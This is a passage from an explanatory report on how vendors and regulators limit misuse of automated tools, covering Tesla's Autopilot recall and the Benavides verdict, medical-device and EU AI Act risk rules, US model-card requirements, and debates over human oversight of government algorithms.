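Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the company tells drivers to stay fully attentive with their hands on the wheel. The cars already had some checks on drivers' attention, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) judged them too weak. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyses 956 reported crashes and finds 467 relevant to the problem. In 211 of these, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

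In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States, to install a software update. The update enlarged the attention warnings on some models. It also made the attention checks stricter just after a driver engaged Autopilot and near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. By the end of 2025 the update had reached 98.8 per cent of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

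NHTSA doubted within months that the update was enough. In April 2024 it opened a new investigation, after 20 crashes involving updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered, and its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

One part of the remedy was an optional setting that let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever. With this setting, accidentally turning the wheel cancelled both steering and speed control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver would realise Autopilot was off. On recalled cars, drivers had to find the setting in a menu, and testers found they could switch it off again while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of another part of the remedy after releasing it. Phil Koopman,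 who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

The 20 crashes show that the update didn't prevent every accident, but they aren't enough to show that it failed. The 467 earlier crashes happened over a much longer period, so a fair comparison requires the number of miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures. Even if the crash rate fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the recall, because Tesla had separately released updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and certain high-speed collisions.

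Some drivers still seem to get round the checks meant to catch them sleeping at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A member of Congress asked NHTSA whether it had tested the safeguards with covered cameras, sunglasses and hats. The videos may involve either Autopilot or Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, and they can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

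### Who can remove a limit

Built-in limits took effect immediately in the police database and in Turnitin's reports, without anyone having to read new instructions. There is less evidence that they changed what people did. The higher police threshold gave officers fewer candidates to pursue, but nobody measured whether they checked the remaining ones more carefully. NHTSA could not even confirm that one of Tesla's changes made the warnings start sooner.

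Whether a limit lasts seems to depend on whom it hinders and whether they can get it removed. Detectives noticed when their searches came back empty, and their forces complained to the NPCC, which controlled the threshold. The people the threshold protected did not know that their custody photographs would otherwise have appeared in a search for somebody else, so they could not object when the NPCC lowered it. A defendant also has no say in whether the police switch on Draft One's planted errors.

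Turnitin's limit has lasted more than two years, perhaps because instructors lost only numbers the company had already told them to distrust. The company could still restore those numbers. Four cases are also too few to prove a general rule.

Organisations can make a limit harder to remove by controlling who may change it and requiring a reason. South Wales Police uses a threshold of 0.64 for live facial recognition, and its policy allows a lower one only "with a full rationale" in the application, according to Biometric Update. This written rule protects the built-in threshold only if somebody reads the rationale and is willing to refuse, but it also creates a record that an inspector can ask to see.

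## How law and safety standards treat written instructions

Axon and Turnitin chose which safeguards to build into their software and which to leave to written advice. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because safety standards and European law rank written instructions last among safeguards. The EU's AI Act uses the same ranking, but the EU has postponed the relevant duties until at least December 2027. American law largely leaves juries to decide, after an accident, whether written instructions were enough.

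### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add protection against it, and they rely on telling the user about it only after that. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, follows this order. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that the preferred option is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, followed by a protective measure that makes harm less likely or less severe.

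| Step | Medical example | Face search equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Equipment whose live parts nobody can touch | Software with no function for searching sketches |
| Protective measure | A pump that won't start above a dose limit | A threshold that the user cannot lower |
| Information and training | A warning that two drugs reinforce each other | A warning that a match is only a lead |

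The last column is an illustration, since ISO 14971 does not cover police software.

A safe design works even if nobody reads the instructions. A written instruction works only if it reaches the user and the user understands it, remembers it and acts on it. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the instruction would work in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

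An on-screen warning still belongs to the last step of risk reduction, providing information. In *Risk minimization*, the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, classes a pop-up about two interacting drugs this way, even though the software displays it. Strom's drug trials fit this classification, since only the near hard stop, which is closer to a protective measure, had a clear benefit.

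For several years, Europe had a stricter rule that barred medical device manufacturers from counting information given to users as risk reduction. The rule appeared in an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which compared the standard with the EU's Medical Devices Directive. The directive required manufacturers to inform users of the risks left over after other measures, and the annex stated that telling users about a leftover risk does not reduce it. A manufacturer could no longer lower a hazard's rating from serious to minor by adding a warning to the manual.

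That position was too strict, because a nurse who learns from the instructions how to sterilise an instrument makes infections less likely. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2021, is worded differently. Manufacturers must reduce risks "in the following order of priority": safe design, then protective measures, then "information for safety" with training where appropriate. A separate sentence requires them to tell users about any remaining risks.

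Under the current wording, an instruction that changes what users do can count as a safety measure, but only after the manufacturer has done what it can through design and protection. A statement that the device sometimes fails does not count, though the manufacturer must still give it to users. The Johner Institute therefore calls it a mistake to think that information can no longer count as reducing risk. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that their measures are effective, which for a warning can mean watching people use the device. A police force that buys face search software has no comparable assurance that anyone has tested the warning about leads with detectives.

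### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for identifying people by their faces, and certain tools for education, policing and the courts. It is unclear whether Turnitin's detector counts, because the Act lists software for detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests", which fits exam monitoring better than checking an essay.

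Article 9(5) sets out the same three steps as device law. The vendor must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Because the second step covers only risks that remain after design, a vendor could not easily justify choosing a warning over a feasible built-in limit, even though the article, unlike the Medical Device Regulation, does not use the words "order of priority".

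Article 9 also requires the vendor to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under such a rule, Amazon would have struggled to argue that searches without a threshold were unforeseeable after the Washington County sheriff's office had told reporters about them. The duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

Article 13 covers the instructions, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the input data it needs, known risks from foreseeable misuse, how to interpret the output, and how to maintain the system. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs on particular groups of people. A vendor that gave police one rule on a question-and-answer page and another on a service card would probably fail the clarity requirement. But the article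 is about information for the deployer, so a vendor could comply by sending the manual to a police procurement office, even if the office never passed it on to detectives.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A safeguard can therefore be a written instruction to the deployer, but the measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

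Under Article 14, the system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias and to override or stop the system. Awareness may not help much, since people in the face experiments followed labels they had been told to ignore. For software that identifies people at a distance, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Governments can exempt the police from this requirement if national law treats it as disproportionate.

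Article 25 deals with deployers who change what a tool is for. If a university turned a general chatbot into a system for marking exams, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a vendor's duties. The original vendor would have to cooperate and supply technical information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives vendors of general tools a reason to put broad exclusions in their terms, even if they expect customers to ignore them.

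Article 26 legally requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system as the vendor instructs. Deployers that fail to do so risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

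The same article puts the rule about investigative leads into law. Police who search for a face after an incident may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output, and they must record each use in the police file. Such a record would help defence lawyers, who in the United States often never learn of a search. But a detective could still argue that the match was not the sole basis for a decision because a witness picked the same lookalike from a lineup.

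A vendor could abuse Article 26 by writing instructions too strict for any customer to follow, then blaming customers who don't follow them. Article 9 should prevent this because it requires vendors to reduce risks by design first, but that depends on regulators being willing to ask why a vendor added an instruction instead of changing the software.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed them, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for biometrics and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that already have their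 own EU safety rules.

The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which was to have the necessary standards and support in place first. The delay also gives vendors more time to sell systems under the older rules. The Act as passed in 2024 exempted most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly, but it gave those meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

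### American model cards for health software

The United States tried a narrower approach by making vendors document their tools. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to supply the model cards described earlier. The cards also had to cover inappropriate uses and how the vendor maintains the tool, as Healthcare Dive reported when the government adopted the rule. The duty covered only predictive tools supplied as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The rule did not require hospitals to read or follow the cards.

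On 26 October 2026 ONC, the federal office in charge, finalized its proposal to abolish the requirement. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped model cards. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Vendors will also lose a duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. That duty included monitoring the tools for declining performance, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

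ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government estimates that the whole package of changes would save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. The FDA cannot fill the whole gap, because many of the tools fall outside its device rules.

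The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race or sex, and the cards made that easier. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same information in their purchase contracts. A large hospital system may get it, but small hospitals have less bargaining power and are already among the least likely to test their models.

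### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was injured.

Tesla told drivers in its instructions to stay attentive, and McGee didn't. The company argued that driver error, not the car's design, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. It also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Lawyers for the victims answered that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, stating the limit in the manual when it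 could have enforced it in the software.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

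Tesla had also objected to the jury hearing chief executive Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but Bloom overruled it, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Those claims affect whether a manual can protect a vendor, because a driver may reasonably give more weight to the chief executive's promises than to a warning in the manual. Under the EU AI Act, sales material similarly counts as part of a system's intended purpose.

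The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand the law to create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Three states have also asked the court to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court doesn't, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

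The defence that the user ignored the manual therefore spared Tesla two thirds of the compensation, but the jury still found the company responsible and awarded punitive damages. Those damages may also reflect other evidence, since the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding data from the crash. One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it is far from clear that a court would treat a face search service as a product, as it does a car. But like Robert Williams in Detroit, Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to any instructions and could not make the user follow them.

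### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as its instructions.

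Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor can still use its manual to show what a product was for, but a judge may ask whether people were likely to use it that way.

A victim in a case like *Benavides* could recover more from the manufacturer under these rules. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and may then try to recover part of it from the other person. If a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation even if the driver was mostly to blame. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the amount. Vendors also can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer like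 the one Rite Aid's first vendor used would not protect them from an injured person's claim.

The directive will help few of the people wrongly accused by police or universities, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. A night in a cell or a withheld degree result qualifies only if it causes one of these harms.

### Vendors or deployers

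Deployers have a strong claim to keep both the freedom to decide how they use a tool and the responsibility for that use. They know the setting, which matters for tools like Epic's sepsis model that need a different threshold in each hospital. They also control what happens after the software produces a result, since only the police can check a suspect's alibi. A vendor liable for every misuse would probably remove useful functions, because it would pay for a wrongful arrest but gain little when a loose search found a missing child.

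Holding deployers responsible also keeps them careful. A hospital that expects its vendor to pay for mistakes has less reason to train its staff. Police forces answer to courts and elected officials, and a company that set their threshold for them would be making public policy in private. American regulators have sometimes held deployers responsible, as when the FTC's order placed its duties on Rite Aid rather than on the vendors.

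Supporters of a duty on vendors to design against misuse point out that misuse is predictable. Amazon knew that its best-known police customer used no threshold, and Tesla knew that some drivers stopped watching the road. A vendor can change its software once for everyone, while hundreds of customers would each have to train current and new staff. The vendor may also be the only party that can see how all its customers use the product.

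In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is seldom the person who gets hurt, since a suspect can't check the detective's software settings and a patient can't tell whether anyone tested the sepsis model.

American courts have a related test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a block costing $100,000 a year would prevent 15 of the 20 patient injuries that misuse of a tool causes each year, and each injury costs $50,000. The block would prevent $750,000 in losses, but *B* also includes the legitimate uses it prevents. If each delayed treatment costs $2,000, the block is still worth having when it delays 100 treatments a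 year, but it costs more than it saves when it delays 400.

The design argument is therefore strongest for measures that don't interfere with legitimate uses. The best example is a safe default, like the one suggested earlier for Amazon's police accounts. It would have taken very little to implement, and police could still have lowered the threshold for a stated reason, which would have kept the flexibility deployers want. The argument is much weaker for corroboration, because the vendor would have to judge evidence it never sees.

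### Green's objection to human oversight

Both positions usually assume that a person will check the output. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Some ban decisions made solely by a machine, some protect officials' discretion to overrule it, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice.

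His second argument is that such policies do harm even when everybody means well. They make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, as arguably happened when the court in *Loomis* allowed COMPAS with a list of cautions. They also shift blame from the vendor and the agency that chose the tool to the official at the end of the process. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

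Events in Britain support the second argument. The Home Office's assurance that trained staff would catch false matches helped keep a biased police algorithm in use, although no one had yet established that staff were catching them.

The first argument is too sweeping. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow scores that the software had computed wrongly. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in Texas, where software approved 62 per cent of requests for treatment and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the software had not approved. They clearly weren't just accepting the software's answer, though this doesn't prove they were right. People seem to do better when they have information the software lacks, and someone comparing two photographs has no such information.

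Another reply is that Green's test could block tools that are better than what they replace. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, so a court that waited for proof of good oversight might make less accurate decisions in the meantime. Green could answer that accuracy is only part of the case for a tool, and that its supporters should have to make that case in public.

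In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepted much of Green's evidence but concluded that institutions should plan for overseers to fail, much as democracies do with officials, for example by making decisions collectively and requiring reasons. He also found that the AI Act, then still a proposal, gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective. European standards could provide that guidance by requiring vendors to test overseers on cases the software gets wrong before anyone counts those overseers as a safeguard.
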